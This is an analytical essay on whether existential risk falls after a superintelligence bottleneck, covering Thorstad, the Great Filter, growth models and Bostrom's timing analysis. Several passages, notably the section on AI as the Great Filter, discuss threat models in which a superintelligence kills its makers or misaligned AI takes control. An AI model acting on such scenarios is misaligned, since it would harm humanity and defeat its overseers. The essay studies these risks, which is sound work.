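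The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed *v*. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The project adds *fr* to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity must also survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it can enjoy *B*.

Take a 10% cut, a risk of 20%, a dangerous period of two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The gain during the dangerous period is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036*v*. The gain afterwards is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*. The same cut was worth 0.1*v* when the danger never ended, so a belief in later safety has made it 160 times as valuable. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries as the value in this example, in both versions of the paper. That is a slip, because his formula and table produce 160*v* only when post-peril risk is 0.01%.)

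The full set of results, all for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, shows how quickly the value falls as the dangerous period lengthens or post-peril risk rises:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

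*High risk, low reward* compares a short period of danger with a long one. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and could then expect a long and happy life, you should do a great deal to improve your chances of surviving. If you faced the same daily risk for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had left.

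A bottleneck around superintelligence could be shorter than any period in the table. If the period of peril ends within this century, the same cut in risk is worth 20*v* at a post-peril risk of 0.1% and 200*v* at 0.01%.

A higher estimate of risk makes reducing it more valuable if the dangerous period is short, but can make it less valuable if the period is long. With one dangerous century and a very safe future, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about ten times as much at a risk of 20% as at 2%, because it removes ten times as many percentage points. With 50 dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the same cut is worth about 7.5*v* at 2% and only 0.1*v* at 20%. So a high estimate of today's risk makes reducing it astronomically valuable only if there is also reason to think that the danger will soon pass, or that the few centuries before the next catastrophe will be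 extraordinarily good.

However, the cut can be very valuable even if we aren't confident that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. The 10% chance alone makes the cut worth 16*v*, as much as if risk were certain to fall to 0.1%. To argue that the value is small, a sceptic has to show that a safe future is very unlikely, which is much harder than showing that it is unproven. Thorstad argues that greater wisdom, greater wealth and space settlement are all unlikely to end the danger quickly enough, but he leaves open whether superintelligence could.

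### The Great Filter

If Sagan was right that many species go through a time of perils, some of them should have survived it. Astronomers might expect to see signs of these survivors, but they have found none. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, based an argument about humanity's prospects on this absence.

Hanson, an economist, begins with the tendency of life on Earth to spread wherever it can. He expects at least some descendants of any successful technological species to do the same in space, even if most prefer to stay at home. Within a million years or so, they would start to visibly rearrange planets and stars. Yet the solar system, the nearby stars and other galaxies all look natural. None of about a billion trillion stars seems to have produced a civilisation that spread widely enough for us to notice.

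He lists nine steps from dead matter to such a civilisation: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilisation like ours, and an explosion of colonisation. At least one step must be extremely improbable, and together the obstacles make up the Great Filter. If the improbable steps are all behind us, humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future. If one lies ahead, almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to spread through space.

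Evidence of life elsewhere would therefore be bad news. In 2008 Bostrom wrote that he hoped searches would find none, as Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports. Simple organisms that had arisen independently would show that the early steps were fairly easy. Complex organisms would be worse news, because they would show that more of the steps behind us were fairly easy and that more of the filter lies ahead.

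We can't tell from the speed of evolution on Earth which steps were hard. Hanson imagines having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where someone opens all five in time, the three hardest take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Someone who saw only the successes couldn't tell a difficult lock from a nearly impossible one. We are in the same position, because only a planet where life got through every step has anyone to study its fossils.

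Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biological evolution. Explanations based on how civilisations behave have to hold for almost every civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance of surviving the stage we have reached would be a terrible danger, but it would account for only six of the 21 powers of ten in his count of stars.

This is the main reason the silence is poor evidence for a transition bottleneck. If 20% or even 90% of civilisations died in the transition, there would still be plenty of survivors, provided that many had reached it. A danger that explained the silence would have to kill practically all of them, which is far worse than most writers on existential risk expect.

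A danger that never ended could eventually destroy almost every civilisation. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a million people or groups could each destroy it with an engineered organism, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. Half of such civilisations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ is left after 56,000. But this is a steady risk of nearly 10% per century, whereas a bottleneck is a period of danger that ends. If the same risk lasted five centuries and then disappeared, about 61% of civilisations would survive. The model also requires that hardly any civilisations escape to other stars during those 56,000 years.

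### Could AI be the filter?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys nearly every technological species. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will usually build superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. The superintelligence might then kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Even before that, military AI might start a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. He concludes that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable, and calls for strict regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on several planets.

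Garrett checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Milky Way are sending out radio signals at any time. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form, the share with planets, the number of suitable planets around each, the shares of those on which life, intelligence and technology arise, and the number of years, *L*, that a civilisation transmits. He puts the product of the astronomical terms at about 0.1 and, optimistically, that of the biological and technological terms also at 0.1. This gives about 0.01 × *L* civilisations, or one or two if *L* is 100 to 200 years.

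The silence is consistent with an estimate of one or two civilisations, and with many other estimates. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be about 100 of them among the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars, and present surveys would probably miss them all. Garrett notes that today's large telescopes cover very little of the sky at once and that radio leakage like ours is hard to detect. He also acknowledges that many biologists would put the biological terms many orders of magnitude lower, which would explain the silence even if civilisations didn't die early.

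A more serious problem is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would survive them. Hanson had already named machine intelligences as likely colonisers, since they could be small, copy themselves and endure long journeys. Garrett agrees that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to colonising the galaxy. An AI takeover would therefore replace one potential coloniser with a better one, and if takeovers were common, we should see more signs of expansion. AI could explain the absence of such signs only if it destroyed its makers and then died out or stayed at home almost every time. A nuclear war could kill both, but Garrett gives no reason to expect nearly every civilisation to end that way.

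*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) extends the point to spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Once a civilisation has launched them, its later extinction no longer explains the silence, because the probes can carry on without it.

Some writers reply that the machines would have no wish to expand. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that intelligent species die out because contraception lets their populations shrink, and that their machines then stop working because machines are only tools and will never become conscious. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious to spread. As Hanson observes in another context, crabgrass doesn't colonise a lawn to fulfil a purpose. Popov suggests that AI would lack the desire for prestige that drives people into space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies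 that an AI could have other reasons to send out probes, such as preserving knowledge or insuring itself against disaster. These replies don't show that every AI would expand, but only a few would have to. If a million AIs had taken over their planets and 99.9% had stayed at home, a thousand would still have set out.

The same paper suggests that the machines might also spread too quietly for astronomers to notice. In that case, we could infer nothing from the silence about how many civilisations had survived.

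If expansion would be visible and most superintelligences would expand, then very few civilisations can have built one. The filter would have to come earlier, either in our biological past or in the time left before superintelligence arrives, which may be only a few years or decades. For the filter to be in our future, some other invention would have to destroy almost every species just before that species built superintelligence, even though different species would probably discover technologies in different orders. This isn't impossible, but a filter in the past is much easier to believe in.

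### Does the silence need explaining?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparently empty universe and the expectation that it should be full of life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the apparent emptiness is not surprising. They trace the expectation of life to the habit of putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation, even though scientific uncertainty about some terms spans many orders of magnitude.

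If a galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and you think it equally likely that civilisations arise on one planet in a million or on one in 10²⁰, the expected number of civilisations is about 5,000. That makes an empty sky seem astonishing, but you also think there is a 50% chance that civilisations are so rare that the galaxy almost certainly contains nobody else. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that we don't need to suppose that civilisations inevitably destroy themselves to explain the empty sky.

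Their argument explains the empty sky without a filter in our future, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, you give a 50% chance to civilisations being extremely rare, 49% to their being common and often spreading, and 1% to their being common but almost always dying young. An empty sky eliminates the second possibility. The chance that civilisations are rare rises to about 98%, and the chance that they almost always die young doubles to about 2%, so a deadly future becomes only slightly more likely.

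The result would change under the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence that observers like you are numerous. If there were a billion times as many civilisations at our stage when life is common, the assumption would raise that 2% to near-certainty. Many philosophers reject it, partly because it would let people conclude that the universe is full of observers without making any observations of the universe. Even someone who accepts it has little reason to think AI takeover is the cause, because whatever kills nearly every civilisation would also have to stop that civilisation's machines from spreading.

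## Would risk fall after superintelligence?

The lack of visible alien civilisations is poor evidence about whether civilisations become safe, so the case for later safety has to rest on what would change once superintelligence existed. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be much more powerful than ours, so on the face of it they should expect the risk to rise.

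### Reasons to expect safety

Besides superintelligent foresight, Bostrom mentions two other developments that might make civilisation much safer after the next few centuries. Civilisation could spread to self-sustaining colonies across several planets and solar systems. It might also have already discovered most of the technologies that could destroy it, so any that were bound to cause a disaster would have done so by then.

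Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, is more confident. In a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, he wrote that the risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived, and briefly gave seven reasons. The table combines his list with Bostrom's.

| Reason | Dangers it would reduce | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent foresight (Bostrom) | Potentially all | As long as the AI stays aligned and people act on its advice |
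| Settling space (both) | Disasters confined to one planet | Indefinitely, with more protection as settlements spread |
| Dangerous technologies already discovered (Bostrom) | Surprises from new inventions | Permanently, though the old weapons would remain |
| Wealth and technology (Shulman) | Natural disasters | As long as civilisation stays advanced |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation (Shulman) | Natural and engineered diseases | Until attackers find a way round them |
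| Protection from nuclear winter (Shulman) | Famine in countries that stayed out of the war | As long as they maintain it |
| Cheap local production (Shulman) | Collapse of long supply chains | As long as communities keep the equipment and knowledge |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI (Shulman) | AI takeover, and many other threats | As long as the defenders stay stronger and aligned |
| AI police that enforce treaties (Shulman) | War with weapons of mass destruction | Billions of years, in Shulman's view |

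Most of these cover only some dangers, and the total risk can't fall below the largest risk that remains. As David Bernard notes in a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Ord's estimate for the next century includes the risk from unaligned AI, plus about 3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. If aligned AI eliminated the risks from AI and pandemics but not the unforeseen dangers, the risk would still be about 3% per century, and civilisation would last about 33 centuries on average. Protection from natural disasters would reduce the risk very little by comparison.

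The defences against disease, nuclear winter and broken supply chains would mostly help some people survive a catastrophe, which could turn many possible extinctions into setbacks. They would be little use against an AI or a government that kept hunting the survivors.

Superintelligent foresight, aligned defenders and AI police could together guard against nearly all the harm people might do to one another. But all three depend on AI staying aligned and on someone giving it enough authority to act, so if one failed, the others probably would too. The nine reasons to expect risk to fall are therefore much less reassuring than nine independent protections would be.

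Enforcement would also have to be extraordinarily reliable to last as long as Shulman suggests. The chance of failure would have to be 1 in 10 million per century for the average wait before a failure to be a billion years. The main reason to think this possible is that Finnveden and colleagues describe methods for copying an AI's goals and checking them against the original. Police who could stop every war could also keep a tyrant in power, so the risk of extinction might fall much further than existential risk as a whole.

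### Wisdom and space settlement

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle its power. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. He argues that humanity as a whole could acquire these virtues even if the average person didn't change much, since a group can have properties that its members lack.

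Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should increase quickly or how it would cut risk enough. Risk would have to drop 2,000-fold to fall from 20% per century to 0.01%. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks, but Thorstad considers these trends moderate, familiar and very unlikely to be enough.

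Thorstad tests the idea on particular virtues. A country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens counts only 5% of the benefit of making the world safer. Uniting all countries would make safety up to 20 times as important to its government, far less than 2,000 times. Some countries have tried to make government more patient by appointing commissioners or assemblies to speak for future generations. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could go far, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

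The calculation about unity considers only how many people each government cares about, but a united world would also have no arms races or wars between great powers. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that such unity is coming. His objection is weaker against Bostrom's appeal to superintelligent foresight, because AI could improve much faster than human character does. Even with that foresight, though, a government could ignore a superintelligent adviser's warning if heeding it meant falling behind a rival.

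Thorstad objects that settling space would help much more against natural dangers than against the largest human-made ones. A second planet is excellent insurance against asteroids, because they are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters account for very little of Ord's estimate, and he puts climate change, where settlement might also help, at only 1 in 1,000 over the next century. The larger dangers are misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligence able to take over the Earth, or that someone able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen couldn't get it to another planet.

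A simple calculation supports him. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be 1 in 10 billion. If there were also a 1% chance of a single disaster destroying every settlement, the risk of losing them all would be about 1%, and adding another hundred settlements would hardly change it.

Settling distant star systems could eventually reduce risk. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star. Thorstad replies that this protection is many millennia away, too late to make the dangerous period short. Settlement could begin much sooner if an intelligence explosion let people launch probes as early as MacAskill expects. But a hostile AI could use the same spacecraft, and Thorstad cites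 writers who think settling space would add to the danger by causing wars.

### How wealth could reduce risk

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he considers among the best for a time of perils. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describes an economy in which people can work on either consumption or safety. The risk at any moment is

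δ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

where *C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total output of safety and δ is a constant. Safety output includes anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, from pollution control to secure laboratories. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it.

Suppose people always devote the same share of the economy to safety, so that *C* and *H* grow at the same rate. If ε is smaller than β, risk falls towards zero. If they are equal, risk stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. If ε is larger, risk keeps rising. With ε at 1.2 and β at 1, for example, doubling both *C* and *H* raises risk by 15%. To keep risk constant while consumption doubled, people would have to increase safety output 2.3-fold.

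Aschenbrenner argues that they might choose to do this and more, because an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive matters as much as ever. Under the assumptions of a later version of the model, a year of life is worth about four years' consumption today. If consumption quadrupled, a year of life would be worth about ten years' consumption at the higher level, or 40 years' at today's level, so people would pay ten times as much for the same reduction in risk.

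In Aschenbrenner's model, people are at first poor enough to care mainly about consumption, and risk rises as the economy grows. Later they move so many workers and scientists into safety that risk falls. This upside-down U is called a Kuznets curve, and some economists expect pollution to follow the same course as countries get richer. The people in the model are selfish and impatient, so the fall doesn't depend on concern for future generations. But if ε is much larger than β and new ideas get harder to find too quickly, a catastrophe is unavoidable in the end.

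In the later version, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make technology the source of danger. Let *A* be the level of technology, which is also the most society could consume, and let *x* be the share of *A* that it does consume, giving up the rest for safety. Risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where β now measures how strongly restraint reduces risk. They assume that β is larger than α, so society can always lower the risk by holding its consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

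Once sacrificing consumption for safety is worthwhile, the best policy balances the benefit of consuming 1% more against the harm from the extra risk. The benefit is proportional to *C*^(1 − γ), where *C* is consumption and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as consumption grows. The harm is proportional to the risk multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the value of the future eventually stops growing, and risk must then fall in proportion to *C*^(1 − γ). With γ at 1.5, a standard figure in economics, risk halves every time consumption quadruples. If γ is 1 or less, risk doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

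Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the risk today is about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the risk peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

However, the risk falls very slowly after the peak. With these figures, consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because society gives up the rest of its potential growth for safety. The risk therefore takes about 170 years to halve and more than 1,000 years to fall to 0.1% per century. Wealth growing at today's pace would produce a long, gradual decline rather than a short bottleneck around superintelligence. If superintelligence raised technological growth to 20% a year, the risk would halve in about 17 years, provided governments could strengthen safety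 measures that quickly.

### Would governments be careful enough?

Thorstad's first criticism of the original model is that consumption has little to do with the risks that worry most people. The danger of an engineered pandemic grows with knowledge of how to make pathogens, and hardly depends on how much people buy. A reader had defended the original assumption in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post where Aschenbrenner introduced his draft. The reader argued that ideas do no harm by themselves but that many laboratories producing exotic organisms might, and conceded that AI could be different, since the damage might be done once anyone knew how to build it. The 2024 model avoids this dispute by linking risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers Thorstad's criticism.

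He also objects that safety research can create new dangers. With existing technology, no amount of labour can stop a large asteroid, so full protection would require a way to deflect one. But anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks the research might add more risk than it removed. The 2024 model deals less well with this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which guarantees that society can always buy more safety, and this is a large part of what a sceptic doubts. They accept that without this assumption, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

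Thorstad, Shulman and others have also criticised the assumption that society chooses the best policy, since no single planner decides how much risk the world should take. In a comment quoted under leopold's post, Shulman says that this assumption leaves out almost all of the problem. If the world chose its spending collectively, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and governments would have prepared well enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19 early. But each country receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, politicians think about their own careers, and countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, a fear that getting richer doesn't remove.

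Suppose the model's world consists of 20 equal countries, and each chooses how much to consume with only its own citizens in mind. Each country then bears the full cost of its restraint but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. In a rough calculation with the simulation's figures, risk peaks about a century later and the chance of survival falls from 65% to less than 5%. In this model, then, a twentyfold change in the importance of safety can turn probable survival into almost certain extinction, whereas Thorstad treated a change of that size as far too small to end the time of perils.

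Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that risk might follow a Kuznets curve unless, for example, a lack of coordination prevented it. The model gives a good reason to expect people to want more safety when they are rich. To get it, they would need agreements that their governments couldn't gain by breaking. Shulman hopes AI police would provide such agreements.

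Another reader of Aschenbrenner's draft noticed that his graphs covered hundreds of years, while most people who worry about AI expect the decisive events within a few decades. If misaligned AI took control before the risk began to fall, wealth would come too late to help. The model also assumes society can adjust risk from year to year, but society might not get a second chance after the first superintelligence.

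### Eighteen premises

Many people expect AI itself to end the danger. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets this argument aside, saying that its conceptual and empirical questions are too difficult for one paper. His later paper against the singularity hypothesis bears on the argument indirectly. If AI never leaves humans far behind, there will be no superintelligence to protect them, but there would also be less danger of one taking over. His objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement leave open whether risk would fall after superintelligence, since the argument from AI is the one most relevant to a transition bottleneck.

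In his analysis for Rethink Priorities, Bernard examines a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis, in which aligned AI ends the danger and makes possible a future so valuable that reducing existential risk matters far more than any other cause. He lists 18 premises, in four groups, that this version may need.

| Group | Number of premises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high now | 6 | Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; nothing else destroys us first |
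| Aligned AI makes risk very low | 5 | Aligned AI can deal with every other danger |
| The future is large and good | 5 | Animals' lives are not too bad; we don't meet aliens |
| The right moral framework | 2 | Value adds up across lives; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the whole argument would be much less likely to hold than any one of them. At 90% each, the chance that all are true is about 15%. At 80% each it is about 2%, and at 50%, one of Bernard's examples, about 0.0004%. He calls the list a first attempt and doesn't defend a probability for each premise. But he thinks it reasonable to give the strong version a low probability, and says that anyone relying on it alone would have to be comfortable acting on a chance of less than 1%.

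Bernard warns that multiplying probabilities this way can mislead. Yudkowsky's criticism of long chains of probabilities could apply here, and many of the premises are probably correlated. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics and wars is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival.

The question of later risk also doesn't depend on all 18 premises. If risk isn't high now, for instance, there is no bottleneck, but the future may still be safe. Only the second group is about whether risk would fall and stay low. Its premises are that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, that it can prevent misaligned AI, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor ever controls it, and that there are no dangers it fails to anticipate. If these five premises are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all of them hold is 59%. If each is 80% likely,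 it is 33%.

Correlation between the premises raises these figures further. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI turns out to be easy to understand and control, and that each of the five premises is 95% likely if it does and 50% likely if it doesn't. Each premise is then 72.5% likely on average, and treating the five as independent gives a 20% chance that all of them hold. The true chance is 40%, because the premises tend to be true together.

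Some of the five may also be stricter than necessary. A bad actor who temporarily gained control might do terrible harm without ending civilisation, and people might find ways to reduce risk without AI. But nobody can list the unknown dangers, so confidence about them is hard to justify. These considerations make a safe future much more plausible than the 18-premise calculation suggests, though they don't establish Shulman's estimate of more than 50%.

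Shulman argues that even a 50% chance of risk falling very low would be enough to give civilisation a long expected future. Suppose risk is equally likely to settle at 10% per century or at 0.01%. Civilisation has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries at 10%, and a 99% chance at 0.01%. If it does last that long, it almost certainly faces the lower risk. Its expected future is about 5,000 centuries, half of what it would be if the lower risk were certain, because the doubt reduces the expected length once rather than every century. Shulman takes this point from the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure how steeply to discount the future, the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods.

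Even a 1% chance of the safer world would give an expected future of about 110 centuries, compared with 10 if the risk were certain to stay at 10%. A 0.0004% chance would add only about four years, so it matters little unless the safe future is vastly longer or better than in this example. Bernard also points out that some theories of rational choice give less weight to improbable outcomes than expected value does. This is a serious difficulty for someone who puts the chance of safety far below 1%, but a minor one at 20% or 40%.

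### More than one bottleneck

Superintelligence might also be only the first of several dangerous transitions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials.

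He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that, for almost any weapon, somebody would use it. Devastation here includes outcomes well short of extinction.

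If every new technology had an independent 1% chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 new technologies and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Bostrom's earlier suggestion that most dangerous technologies will already have appeared is hopeful, because it implies that there will eventually be no new technologies left to discover. Superintelligence could bring that about quickly, but many technologies would then arrive within a few years, leaving people less time to react to each one.

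Running out of new technologies to invent would not make the existing ones safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of living with a technology, which they call state risk, from the risk of introducing it, which they call transition risk. Testing the first atomic bomb carried transition risk, while living with nuclear arsenals carries state risk. A weapon that posed even a small constant risk would make a very long future unlikely.

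Bernard's list for Rethink Priorities includes several ways in which danger could return. Civilisation might survive the arrival of AI and then face a second "great filter". Aligned AI might advance research in biotechnology and other fields faster than it improves people's ability to manage the risks. Biological attack might become permanently easier than defence, so that safety would require more surveillance than people would accept. Someone might also build a misaligned AI long after the first aligned one, perhaps when the original safeguards have weakened.

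Conflict among AIs could have the same result even if every AI were aligned. If every country had a superintelligence that faithfully pursued its interests, the countries would still disagree about territory, resources and the balance of power, and their AIs would design better weapons. Shulman blames war and military spending on failures of bargaining. AI could help by making promises easier to verify and enforce, as in MacAskill's example of two countries that build AI to uphold a treaty. It could also make a surprise attack more tempting, if the attacker could disable the other side's machines. The outcome may depend on whether countries can make binding agreements before such weapons are built.

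Several bottlenecks would be worse than one, but they wouldn't necessarily doom civilisation. Suppose each has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the periods between them are safe. After surviving one, civilisation has a fixed chance *c* of facing another. Its chance of eventually reaching lasting safety is then 0.8(1 − *c*)/(1 − 0.8*c*).

| Chance of another bottleneck after each one | Chance of reaching lasting safety |
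|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

A second or third dangerous transition would therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the value of surviving the first. Lasting safety would become improbable only if the series of transitions were very long. The series might well be shorter if survivors learned from each crisis, or if one crisis led to institutions strong enough to prevent the next. But a civilisation that had survived by luck and was still divided among armed rivals would have little reason to expect better odds the next time.

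## Does the bottleneck favour haste or delay?

People can agree that superintelligence will bring one dangerous transition, followed by safety, and still disagree about when to begin it. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but meanwhile people keep dying and other threats remain. How much those losses matter depends largely on whether we give moral weight to people who don't yet exist.

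In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much delay would lose if possible future lives count fully. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. With digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

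Bostrom nevertheless puts reducing existential risk ahead of haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1% of the total, while an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

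That comparison leaves out the other dangers civilisation faces while it waits. Suppose that everything except AI carries an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and that superintelligence would end that risk. A year's delay then reduces the future's expected value by 0.1%, a million times the loss from unused starlight. There is still a case for some delay, but not for a delay of ten million years.

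Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to creating additional people. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years on average. Faster progress might let some existing people live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, so anyone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

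### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs haste against delay for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison, because the patient will die without the operation.

In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they can expect to live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

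1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The figure of 40 years is the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. This is slightly too low, since people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 years would still give a threshold of 96%. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. Bostrom calls this conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections. In a discussion of the paper, he said he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

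The threshold depends much more on whether superintelligence cures ageing than on whether it brings lasting safety. If remaining life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. If ageing were cured but a post-peril risk of 10% per century remained, life expectancy would be about 570 years and the threshold would still be 93%.

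Nearly everyone would also have to receive the treatment. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that average life expectancy would hardly change if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The gain would be about four and a half hours. The threshold would be 77% if one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived as they do now, and 25% if one in a hundred received it.

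### The best time to launch

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, because people could wait while researchers made the launch safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of failure fall by a fixed percentage each year. Let *m* be people's yearly death rate before the launch, *L* their life expectancy after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

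(*m* − 1/*L*) / (*m* + *r*)

With 40 years of life expectancy, *m* is 2.5%. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die before the launch, including about 2% who would have survived it. These effects nearly cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the safety work is soon done, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate or when the initial risk is extremely high.

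Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how they change the best wait, with each column keeping the assumptions of the one before.

| Initial risk, and how fast it falls | Basic model | Future discounted at 3% a year | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth progressively less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20%, falling 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
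| 50%, falling 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

(The paper's table for the basic model contains a slip, which another commenter found. For an initial risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.)

Discounting means caring less about a benefit the later it comes. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. Discounting therefore cuts the value of the longer life from 35 times that of the shorter one to less than twice, and lowers the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. Someone who cares only about living people but is moderately impatient should therefore reject most of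 the gambles that are worth taking under the simplest model.

Making life after the launch twice as good raises that limit to 72% and shortens the waits. Further improvements have less and less effect, because once that life is good enough, the choice depends mainly on the chance of living to enjoy it. The last column reflects that most people wouldn't toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

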